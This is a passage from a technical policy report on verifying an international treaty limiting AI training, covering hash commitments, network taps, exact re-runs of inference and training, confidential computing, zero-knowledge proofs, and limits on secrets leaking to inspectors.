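Under a ceiling on training, the cruder rule that counts all computing would avoid many of these questions. A weather service that used 2,000 chips for 30 days could have performed at most about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2 percent of a ceiling of 10²⁶, so it wouldn't have to explain its simulations. The rule works less well when all training at a site is banned, because even one small training job would be a violation and the weather service would have to show that it hadn't run one.

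### Personal data

Cloud companies' records can include email addresses, identity documents, credit card numbers and the websites that users visited. Heim and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection law places fewer restrictions on information about companies than on information about people. Nearly all customers able to train very large models are companies, so inspectors can do most of their work with company accounts and chip-hours, and the log can leave out employees' names.

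Job names and directories need more care. The Japanese project, for example, adapted its models to match health records with standard medical codes. A directory name in such a project could include the name of a hospital or a group of patients. Users' chatbot questions are less likely to appear in the scheduler, because a chatbot service can run as one job for weeks or months and keep its conversations in separate files. Inspectors who only want to account for chip time don't need those files.

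Sending personal data to foreign inspectors could be unlawful even if the two governments are allies. The European Court of Justice has overturned two successive arrangements for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. Removing personal data from the records would be safer than relying on a new treaty exception, which might face the same challenge.

### Military workloads

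Some cloud companies also store classified government data. For an army or intelligence agency, even an entry without names could reveal too much, because a sudden rise in chip use might show that an operation was about to begin. Delaying the records would help, but they might also want to hide their usual level of activity.

The parties could exempt a block of chips for secret work and tell inspectors only how many chips it contains. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could rule out a faster violation there even if they assumed the whole block was used for training. But several exempt blocks might train one model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may require inspectors to monitor even sites with around 5,000 chips. The parties would therefore have to limit the total number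 of exempt chips in each country, and the inspecting party would need a way to confirm that no block had grown.

States could also build data centers for commercial AI away from military and intelligence sites. Inspectors could then examine the commercial buildings without passing classified computers, and commercial customers would never share servers with an intelligence agency. This would be expensive for governments that already rent space in commercial data centers, because they would have to move their secret work elsewhere. It would also make military sites easier for an enemy to identify. If the treaty limited military AI as well, inspectors would still need evidence from inside the military sites.

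## Checking weights, code and data without disclosing them

Someone has to examine the weights, code and data to determine which model a data center ran or what data went into it, because chip counts, power readings and job records can't show this. A sealed evaluation environment inside the facility could examine them and release only a verdict, but inspectors would also need evidence that the facility really used those files.

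### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore give inspectors the hash of a model's weights today and load the weights into a sealed computer a year later. If the computer calculates the same hash, the weights haven't changed.

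A hash doesn't protect a file whose contents are easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a record reads "4,096 chips" can hash that text and see whether the two hashes match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and to keep that number secret for as long as the record must stay secret.

For a large collection of files, the parties can use a Merkle tree. Software hashes each file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The inspected party hands over the root. To prove later that a certain file belonged to the collection, it supplies the file and one hash for each level of the tree. For a million files, the proof requires 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the party does not have to disclose any other file.

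The parties have to agree exactly what goes into the hash. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) warns that a scheme that doesn't fix the order of a model's weights could give the same hash to two models with very different properties. A commitment also proves only that a file hasn't changed. A developer could commit to one model and serve another to its customers, so inspectors need evidence from the running system.

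### Following one request

In Cankaya's design, that evidence comes from network taps. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract.

1. The request enters a group of servers over a network link, and the summary leaves over the same link. A tap copies everything that crosses it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It has no information about where the request starts or ends, or what kind of data it is.
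3. Both parties receive the hashes and store them. The inspected party recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
4. The inspected party keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
5. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the inspected party to produce the data behind them.
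6. The contract and the summary enter a sealed evaluation environment inside the facility, along with the model's weights and a record of how the model ran. Computers there hash the data and compare the result with the stored hashes.
7. The computers run the model on the contract again and check whether they get the same summary.
8. Software checks the request against the treaty, for example by looking for the model on the list of approved ones.
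9. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes to both parties. For a request that complied, it might contain only the hashes that the inspectors had challenged.

The inspectors learn that a random piece of traffic was compliant, and the contract, summary and weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the inspected party fails the challenge. If the re-run gives a different summary, the record of how the model ran may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the servers may have done something other than the work declared in the manifest. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict is released and the parties investigate. Cankaya doesn't specify how they would investigate, because part of that question is political.

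His design keeps the tap simple because it has to process all of the traffic. He suggests fixed circuits that run no software, which would leave an attacker very little to exploit. The complicated analysis happens in the sealed environment, which handles only a small sample and can do so without delaying customers.

For inference, a tap could cover a group of a few hundred chips, and the traffic crossing it would be mostly text, files and control messages. Training is much harder to cover, because either the group might have to include the whole cluster or the taps would have to work on the far faster links between chips, where Cankaya expects they could record only random samples.

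Even when servers run inference, much of their traffic is file transfers, remote logins and the like. Ideally, a computer could recalculate everything that leaves the servers from what entered them. Cankaya asks his readers how feasible this is and how much traffic of each kind enters and leaves an AI data center.

### Why a re-run gives different numbers

Step 7 is harder than it sounds because running the same model on the same text often gives a slightly different result. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00 because both additions round down, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

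A chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles at once. A tiny difference can change one token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, and every later token depends on that one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a model with 235 billion weights. The test produced 80 different answers, although the software always chose the most likely next token.

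An inspector could tolerate small differences between the original output and a re-run. Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. When Karvonen and colleagues re-ran models with the original seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. For the rest, their software calculates how close the claimed token came to being the re-run's choice. With 300 tokens, the software could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights had been rounded to four bits. Subtler changes were harder to detect, especially when the original and the re-run used different chips.

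Re-running a request also takes less computing time than answering it did, because the inspector's computer already has the finished answer and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say this often gives three to five times the throughput.

Any tolerance leaves some room for violations, so an exact match would be better evidence. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya shows that most of the seemingly random variation is deterministic. Repeated runs on the same model of Nvidia chip gave identical bits when the software and batch size also stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they finished.

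To repeat a calculation exactly, an inspector's computer therefore needs five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the work was divided among chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass. An exact match also helps confirm the batch size and therefore how much other work the chip was doing.

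Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so inspectors wouldn't need an Nvidia chip that they trust. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. In one test of the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, all 71 million intermediate values matched. He hasn't extended the emulator to mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, but he expects that to require no new kinds of arithmetic.

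Emulation is slow, but it can be limited to a small sample of requests. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with the emulator's overhead. If one request in 1,000 were misreported, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the misreported requests.

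This assumes that the 3,200 requests are independent, but his estimate takes them from only 50 batches. If misreported requests came in whole batches, the chance would be about 5 percent. Inspectors could avoid this by taking each request from a different batch. In his tests, the number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their content didn't.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that inspectors will still need to tolerate some mismatch, because companies use many kinds of chips and software. That is probably right for a customer checking a commercial service. A treaty could make exact matching more realistic by requiring the inspected party to record all five items. But the party would then have to put its custom software in the sealed environment too.

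Another solution is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this, but it slows the work considerably. On an Nvidia A100, training a Llama model with one billion weights took 67 percent longer, and fine-tuning one with eight billion took 126 percent longer. The software also works only on single chips and with 32-bit numbers, while developers usually train large models on many chips and with shorter numbers. The slowdown may be shrinking, since Cankaya cites a 2025 method that reduced throughput by about 20 percent and a 2026 report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead.

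### Re-running parts of a training run

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it, since repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A computer in the sealed environment loads one checkpoint, continues training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

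Researchers have worked on this since at least 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning. For treaties, Scher and Thiergart credit Shavit (2023) with earlier work on having individual chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of that snapshot. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added a memorization test, which relies on the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just trained on, so a checkpoint contains some evidence of its most recent data. Arun and colleagues object that Jia's and Choi's methods lack rigorous guarantees. Deliberate deception has also made this kind of check less reliable.

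*SciCheck* (2026) describes a newer version of the procedure. The developer divides the run into segments and records the starting checkpoint, the data and the final weights of each. It puts the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. After that, a random number that nobody could have known in advance determines which segments to check. The developer keeps those and deletes the others, so it doesn't have to store every checkpoint until the end of the run.

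Another computer re-runs the chosen segments and calculates the relative error:

distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded ones ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

If a training segment moved the weights by 100 units and the re-run ended 1 unit from the recorded result, the relative error is 1 percent. Dividing the error by the distance the weights moved matters because an error of 1 unit would be alarming in a segment that moved them by only 2.

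The segments also have to form one continuous run. Baker and colleagues would require the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, so that the developer can't choose them to suit a false account. They also suggest re-running a few segments and applying tests that take little compute to every segment.

For a large model, whether this is practical depends on the length of the segments. In a run like that of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, 16 million tokens per step and about 975,000 steps, each step takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the inspecting party had a single rack of 72 chips in the sealed environment, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, re-running one step would take about 23 minutes, and a segment of 1,000 steps would take almost 16 days.

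Re-running 300 random single steps would take less than five days and have a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 percent of the steps. But the rack needs the model's exact state just before each of those steps, and a full checkpoint takes up 5.7 terabytes. If the developer saved one every 1,000 steps, it would have to recreate each missing state by repeating an average of 500 steps on its own cluster. For 300 checks, the extra computing would equal about 15 percent of the original run.

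The developer would also need a fingerprint of the weights after every step, to prove that the recreated state matches the original. Full hashes of large models are slow to calculate. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds on one computer to hash the state of a model with eight billion weights, while a training step for Llama 3.1 takes about six seconds on its cluster.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster fingerprint. Software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes those numbers. It does this at every update, hashes the data as well, and occasionally repeats an update to check it. On a model with two billion weights, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory.

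Inspectors can also use the data hashes to check whether the developer trained on a particular text. This helps because random re-runs are poor at catching rare events. If only 100 of the 975,000 steps used forbidden data, a sample of 300 would have about a 3 percent chance of including one. But hashes can match only exact passages, so they would be more useful for enforcing a rule against a known document than a rule against a whole subject.

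Liu and Sharma designed their system for research papers, and part of it would be unsuitable for a treaty. The records depend on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer. The method assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, but a government might well be able to. In a treaty, the program would have to run on hardware that the inspecting party trusts.

Exact re-runs are also harder for training than for inference. Cankaya tested only inference, and he notes that training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and he says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. *OVIG* (2026) is more cautious, describing exact replay as difficult in training software optimized for speed. It instead compares the gradients, which are the calculated corrections to the weights, and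 accepts small differences.

### Confidential computing

All of these checks need a computer that both sides trust. Confidential computing could provide one by running software in a protected area of the chip that the machine's owner cannot access.

The chip maker burns a secret key into the chip. When the software starts, the chip hashes it and encrypts the software's memory. The chip then signs a report containing the hash, and a remote user checks the signature against the maker's certificate. If the hash matches that of the expected software, the user sends the secret data. An inspector could use such a report to confirm that a server is running agreed software, such as a program that loads only approved models and keeps a log.

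Confidential computing is the most mature of the options. Gloria Z describes AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp that already use it, and Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode. A treaty could therefore build on equipment that companies have bought for commercial reasons. She expects it to reduce performance somewhat, because developers optimize most inference software for speed. She also notes that the largest models need many chips, so the protected area has to cover all of them.

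The makers designed these features mainly to keep out other software and dishonest administrators. Under a treaty, the inspected party owns the building and can work on the chips undisturbed. Gloria Z considers physical attacks relatively easy in that situation, and researchers have also found many side channels. Anyone who obtained a maker's signing keys could produce valid reports without having the chip. Since AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American companies, China would have little reason to rely on their keys.

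A report also covers only one protected area, so it can't show that the rest of the machine was idle. Gloria Z calculates that 1 percent of the chips at a 10,000-chip site could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days, so inspectors would still need to account for the site's full capacity.

The hash in the report is useful only if someone has reviewed the software it identifies. Inspectors would need to know that the running program came from the source code they reviewed, but few companies set up their software so that outsiders can rebuild it exactly. The source code may also be secret. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, which Cankaya cites, a language model reads private files and answers questions about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, but the model could misinterpret the code, and files written to mislead it would make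 its answers less reliable.

### A computer for each side

Cankaya proposes a sealed environment containing at least three small clusters, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. He argues that rival states should do this instead of trying to build chips that both trust. All the clusters would receive the same data, and a verdict would leave the environment only if they agreed. Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy the optical signals.

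A state may not fully trust even its own cluster, since the cluster could contain foreign AI chips. Cankaya would have a small, simple device manage the fast chip. The device passes on the inputs of a calculation but withholds the result the inspected party claims, then compares that result with the one the fast chip returns. A compromised chip couldn't just repeat the claimed result, because the device never sent it.

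If the clusters disagree, the method in *Verde* could help find out why. Two computers that ran the same program compare hashes of their intermediate results until they find the first operation on which they differ. A referee then has to repeat only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If at least one computer is honest, the referee accepts the right answer. But this works only if honest computers always produce bit-for-bit identical results.

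Cankaya thinks three racks might be enough for the sealed environment, and wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has built the system, so these figures are goals. Having only three racks could limit how much training inspectors can repeat, as the earlier example of a large training run shows.

The weakness of this approach is that a programmable computer supplied by a rival state handles the inspected party's weights and customer data in readable form. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, so the room and the link that carries the verdict out would need extremely tight security. The clusters should also have different designs and suppliers, because a shared flaw could defeat the comparison.

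### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the sealed environment. The inspected party's computer would produce a proof that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output. The inspecting party would check the proof off-site on its own computer, and none of its equipment would handle the secret data.

Producing such proofs is very slow. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. These are some of the published results:

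| Calculation proved | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, with ZKML (2024) | 81 million weights | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| One pass through the model, with zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| One token, with a compiler by Chen and colleagues (2025) | 7 billion weights | About 2,646 seconds |
| One training update, with a system by Sun and colleagues (2025) | 10 million weights | Less than a second |

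Researchers disagree about what the 803 seconds in the zkLLM result covers. Karvonen and colleagues treat it as the time for one token, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. Cankaya treats it as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens. His reading seems more plausible, because a finished answer can go through the model in one pass, as it does in Karvonen and colleagues' re-running method.

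According to Cankaya, zero-knowledge proofs may already be fast enough for spot checks. One A100 chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 A100s could produce about 11,000. If all 11,000 proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rule, even at a company with 200,000 chips.

The largest current models have far more than 13 billion weights. For a model 100 times that size, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, based on how zkLLM's proving time grew with model size. The same check would then need 1,000 chips. If proving time grew in proportion to model size instead, the check would need 10,000 chips, or 5 percent of the company's total.

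Zero-knowledge proofs have two further problems. They work with whole numbers, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the AI chip performed. Either the proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding exactly, which nobody has managed, or the inspectors would have to accept small differences. Most systems also require the inspected party to reveal the model's architecture. Cankaya cites a method that hides everything except the approximate size, but it is for convolutional networks, which are mainly used for images.

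| Basis of trust | What the parties have to trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip maker, its keys and the protected hardware | Little new hardware, some loss of speed | The inspected party has physical access to the chips |
| A computer for each side | Its own computer, the simple shared parts and the guards | Goal of less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware | A rival's computer handles readable secrets |
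| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Minutes of chip time per request, even for fairly small models | Too slow for large-scale training, and usually reveals the architecture |

For rival states, separate computers look like the best option in the near term, because neither side has to rely on the other's chip makers and the re-runs are practical. Confidential computing could add some protection inside each cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs would be preferable if they became fast enough, since the inspected party wouldn't have to give a rival's computer access to its weights. All three approaches still need taps or similar evidence to link the files to what the servers did.

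### What exists so far

Several parts of Cankaya's design are available or have working prototypes, but the complete system exists only on paper.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy network traffic | Commercial products, in use at the Frankfurt stock exchange, among other places |
| Taps that hash all traffic without software | Researchers have designed fast hashing circuits; Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
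| Exact re-runs of inference | Works on several Nvidia chips; the emulator works for a model with four billion weights |
| Fingerprints and re-runs of training | Tests on models with up to two billion weights |
| Confidential computing | Commercial products, but not designed for rival states |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Research software for models with up to 13 billion weights |
| Sealed evaluation environment with a computer for each side | Design only, although nuclear information barriers are a partial precedent |

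The biggest gap is in training. The largest model in *Training Witnesses* has about a two-hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1, and exact re-runs become harder when thousands of chips exchange results. Inference is a more realistic place to start. Karvonen and colleagues have used their method to check outside companies that run an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. Two governments could test taps and a sealed environment on the same model without risking any secret weights.

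## Keeping inspectors and their equipment from carrying secrets out

An inspection would put a rival state's equipment next to secret model weights and customer data. The inspected party would have to treat every meter, tap and visitor as a possible means of spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

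Cankaya considers three ways a dishonest inspecting party could get secrets out of a monitored facility. It could use the link that carries the official results, side channels that pass through the walls, or its own inspectors and guards.

### The official link

A network tap is among the most dangerous devices an inspector could install, because it may make a readable copy of everything that enters and leaves a group of servers. The inspected party can accept a tap only if it outputs nothing but hashes.

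A device can hide a message only where it has a choice. If it could send any of N different signals at a given moment, its choice can carry at most:

leakage = log₂ N bits

A device that can freely choose between "pass" and "fail" can send one bit of secret information, and one that can freely fill a 32-byte field can send 256 bits. The hash of a given piece of traffic has only one correct value, so a device that sends the correct hash can't hide a message in it. Most of the defenses in Cankaya's design remove choices or let the other side see when a device has sent something it shouldn't.

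1. **One-way links.** Inspectors have to send requests into the sealed evaluation environment, and nothing should come back along the same fiber. The sending end therefore has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a light sensor but no laser. An isolator between them blocks light in the wrong direction, and the inspected party monitors both sides of it.
2. **A split fiber.** A splitter divides the light leaving the tap into two identical copies, one for each party, so the inspected party can check the hashes against its own record of the traffic. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could contain a message. Both parties note when the hashes arrive instead.
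3. **Re-sending.** A correct hash could still travel on light that carries extra information. If the tap could choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments to send it, the timing alone could carry about ten bits. A device belonging to the inspected party therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends in batches or at random times. A second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, so inspectors can check that the hashes are unchanged.
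4. **Agreement before release.** A verdict leaves the sealed environment only if the computers there agree on it.

With the tap, a false hash might leave the building before the inspected party discovered it. The re-sending device could prevent this by holding each batch of hashes until the comparison is complete, which would delay the hashes slightly but not the customers' traffic.

Some network traffic has to contain random numbers for security, and whoever picks a random number can hide a message in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* solves this with a digital coin flip. Each party's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. The devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, putting a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one party chose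 randomly.

### Glass instead of silicon

Neither side has to trust the other's chips in this scheme. If the inspecting party hides a spying circuit in the tap, the circuit can read secrets, but it can send them out only by altering the hashes, which the inspected party checks, or the light, which the re-sending device replaces. If the inspected party hides a circuit in the re-sending device, any change it makes to the hashes appears in the copy that returns to the tap. Each party has to trust its own chips to make the comparison, and both have to trust the glass that copies the light.

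Glass parts are much easier to check than chips. The simplest splitter is made of optical fibers with fused cores, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to swap, so that the parties can send one to a laboratory at short notice. By contrast, researchers have sabotaged a chip without altering its layout, by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya would therefore never have a party trust a chip it didn't make in its own country, even after an inspection.

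A splitter contains no secret to steal. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that the guarantees of confidential computing, by contrast, fail if the secrets stored in the chips leak.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design in which the inspecting party's device records only hashes of encrypted traffic, so a compromised device would have access to less information. To check a sample, the inspected party's computer could repeat the work inside an enclosure that the inspecting party controls. Only the inspected party's own computer would then process the secrets, but it would do so in a space controlled by a rival. Alternatively, the inspecting party's computer could repeat the work inside an enclosure that the inspected party controls. A rival's computer would then process the secrets, but the inspected party would control every way out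 of the enclosure. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof.

### How fast secrets could leak

A narrow channel is a poor way to steal a large model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from Cankaya's institute, gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and a leak of five kilobits per second:

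70 × 10⁹ weights × 8 bits = 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits

5.6 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years

In this example, the inspected party smuggles data out past the inspectors' taps, and MIRI considers a few kilobits per second of such smuggling tolerable. The same rate would be far too high for leaks to the inspecting party, because many valuable secrets are much smaller than a set of model weights.

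*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems as often compact and easy to transfer. Such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The essentials of a training recipe, such as the data mix, the order of the stages and the main settings, might fit into four kilobytes, a little over a page of text.

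| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second | Time at one bit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 years | 1.5 billion years |
| Training recipe of four kilobytes | 32,000 | 6.4 seconds | 88 years |
| Encryption key | 256 | 0.05 seconds | 8 months |
| Number of layers | 8 | Under 0.01 seconds | 8 days |

The encryption key is short, but a spy who already had an encrypted copy of the much larger weights could use it to decrypt them. This is a good reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential data must not leave the facility, even in encrypted form.

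Deliberate faults can still leak secrets one bit at a time. The inspecting party's computer in the sealed environment could give a false verdict, so that the computers disagree and no verdict comes out. If it did this only when the model had more than 100 layers, the inspectors could learn whether the model had more than 100 layers from whether a verdict came out. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if a device exceeds it.

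The number of separate verdicts matters as much as the number of faults. Suppose the sealed environment checks 3,200 requests a day, as in Cankaya's estimate for re-running inference, and all comply.

| What the environment releases | Most a dishonest computer could leak per day | Time to leak the four-kilobyte recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 separate verdicts, with no limit on faults | 3,200 bits | 10 days |
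| 3,200 separate verdicts, with at most one fault a day | About 12 bits | 7.5 years |
| One combined verdict a day | 1 bit | 88 years |

In the second row, one fault can carry about 12 bits because the computer can choose which of the 3,200 verdicts to block. Combining the verdicts into one removes that choice, but if a check failed, inspectors wouldn't know which request caused the failure until the parties investigated on site.

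The limit on faults can't be zero, because machines fail even when nobody has rigged them. The 16,000-chip training run that stopped 419 times in 54 days had about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, three racks of 72 chips would be interrupted about every ten days. Repeating the check after a fault would often recover the missing verdict, but each repetition gives a rigged computer another chance to leak a bit. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries the parties should accept.

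Secret tests create a similar risk. The inspecting party may want to hide its test questions so that a developer can't prepare for them, but then the developer can't check what the questions are designed to find out. Baker and colleagues point out that a one-bit verdict limits what the inspecting party can learn here too. Showing the developer more of the tests would reassure it further but also make the tests easier to cheat.

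### Walls and cables

Chips and cables can give off radio waves, sound and electrical signals, so a device doesn't need an official link to send something out. The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits how much information such a channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

In the Shannon-Hartley formula, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), C is the maximum number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range in hertz, and S and N are the power of the signal and of the noise. A metal enclosure reduces S at the receiver, and a noise generator increases N. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to one kilobit per second, the noise would have to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

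MIRI cites tests in which enclosures weakened radio signals by a factor of ten billion across a wide range of frequencies. An AI rack is harder to enclose because it needs openings for cooling air, power cables and fiber. MIRI therefore combines simpler enclosures with filters, noise, sensors and inspections. It estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or up to about 0.5 percent of the racks' price. The figures come from a three-week research project, and the parties would need to build and attack a prototype before relying on them.

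A leak of even one kilobit per second would be too much for the sealed environment, because the four-kilobyte recipe would get out in 32 seconds. But the environment may occupy only three racks, so the parties could afford much heavier shielding and more guards for it than for a whole data center.

The number of sealed rooms also matters. If each room independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, 50 rooms would have a 39 percent chance of at least one leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but secret data would have to be sent to them. Cankaya prefers a room in each facility on secrecy grounds, but he acknowledges that every additional room is another place that could leak.

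The inspecting party would also want sensors to detect hidden transmitters among the inspected party's servers. These sensors could themselves be used for spying. In an earlier experiment, a three-dollar magnetic sensor beside a power cable revealed a neural network's architecture. In Cankaya's design, the sensors send only an alarm.

Cankaya leaves open how to install the equipment, how to power it securely, and which device should enter the inspectors' requests before the fiber splits. An attacker could also practice in secret on a copy of the system. Each party has to trust its own computers, and both have to trust that the guards will notice any unauthorized change. In a discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a commenter adds that the parties need a chip-tracking method they both trust, to rule out hidden data centers. Cankaya agrees but leaves that problem to others.

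### What inspectors carry and remember

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an adversary could obtain algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. An insight can leak through a conversation or a screen left on, and technical controls on a network would not prevent that.

Cankaya suggests that the inspected party require inspection teams to have members from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This would make it harder for one intelligence agency to control a whole team and for an inspector to plant a device unnoticed, though colleagues can't see what an inspector is memorizing.

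The parties could require inspectors to leave phones, watches and computers outside and use only equipment that stays at the site. Inspectors could write their notes on numbered pages, and the host could review them for secrets unrelated to the inspection before the team left. If the two sides disagreed about a page, they could lock it in a jointly sealed cabinet, as is done with reference photographs at centrifuge plants. This would keep the host from removing evidence of a violation by calling it a secret.

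Equipment sometimes has to leave the site. MIRI wants inspectors to be able to take some hardware apart, perhaps in their own laboratory, where they would have almost unlimited time to look for hidden parts and also to study the chip maker's design. Before any server left, the owner could remove its storage drives and overwrite the remaining memory with random data. Cankaya estimates that overwriting takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. The chip design would still be exposed, so the parties might prefer to take the hardware apart at a laboratory on the site, with both sides present. Destroying ten racks in either place would cost $40 million at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack.

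An expert's memory is the hardest thing to control. A technician sent to read serial numbers may see a diagram of a new training method and not understand it, while a machine learning researcher may grasp it in a few seconds. But the researcher is also more likely to recognize a false explanation. The inspecting party therefore has reason to send its best people, while the inspected party has reason to prefer less knowledgeable visitors.

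Dividing the work could limit what each inspector learns. Technicians could check chips and cables, and researchers could write the tests for the sealed environment without entering the data hall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend the same principle inside AI companies, so that fewer people know the whole of a valuable method. Inspectors could still combine their knowledge after the visit, so this would slow a leak more than prevent it.

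For a data center that both sides trust, Scher and Thiergart suggest permanent staff with limited outside contact. The parties could also bar former inspectors from working on AI development for a time. If the computing needed to reach a given performance keeps halving every eight months, two-year-old methods will need about eight times as much computing as current ones. Much of what an inspector remembers would be out of date by then, though a few ideas might stay valuable for longer. Few leading researchers would accept such terms, and an employment ban wouldn't stop an inspector from briefing an intelligence agency right after a visit.

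### Inspecting a high-security data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that would protect trained models from the most capable states. The design separates the system into strictly controlled parts and uses one-way links. It also relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component meets its specification. RAND says developers could build such centers now with proven technology, but the restrictions on connections, software and physical access make them unsuitable for many uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

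RAND designed these centers to prevent theft, and the same features could help inspectors in some ways and hinder them in others.

| Feature | How it could help inspectors | How it could hinder them |
|---|---|---|
| Limited connections | They have fewer links to tap | Each monitoring device adds a link that the owner wanted to avoid |
| Fixed software | They can review one version and repeat its work exactly | The owner may resist changes to monitoring software |
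| Strict separation | The owner can open one part without exposing the rest | They may not know what is in the closed parts |
| Formal methods | Both sides can check the proofs | A proof about a design doesn't show that the factory built it correctly |
| Restricted physical access | Fewer people could tamper with their equipment | Random checks at short notice are harder to arrange |

If the rule is that only approved models may run, a center like this would probably be easier to inspect than an ordinary one. It has few links and stable software, so the inspected party could explain most of the traffic, and inspectors would have fewer reasons to ask for more data. Visits would be harder, so it would make sense to plan the taps, the sealed room and the inspectors' route before construction, as Durst and colleagues advised for centrifuge plants. Adding them later could force the owner to change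 a design whose security depends on having few features.

These advantages apply mainly to inference. In a large training run, chips exchange far more data and engineers often change the code, so an owner would find it harder to limit the number of connections and keep the software fixed.

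## Confidentiality rules and disputes over access

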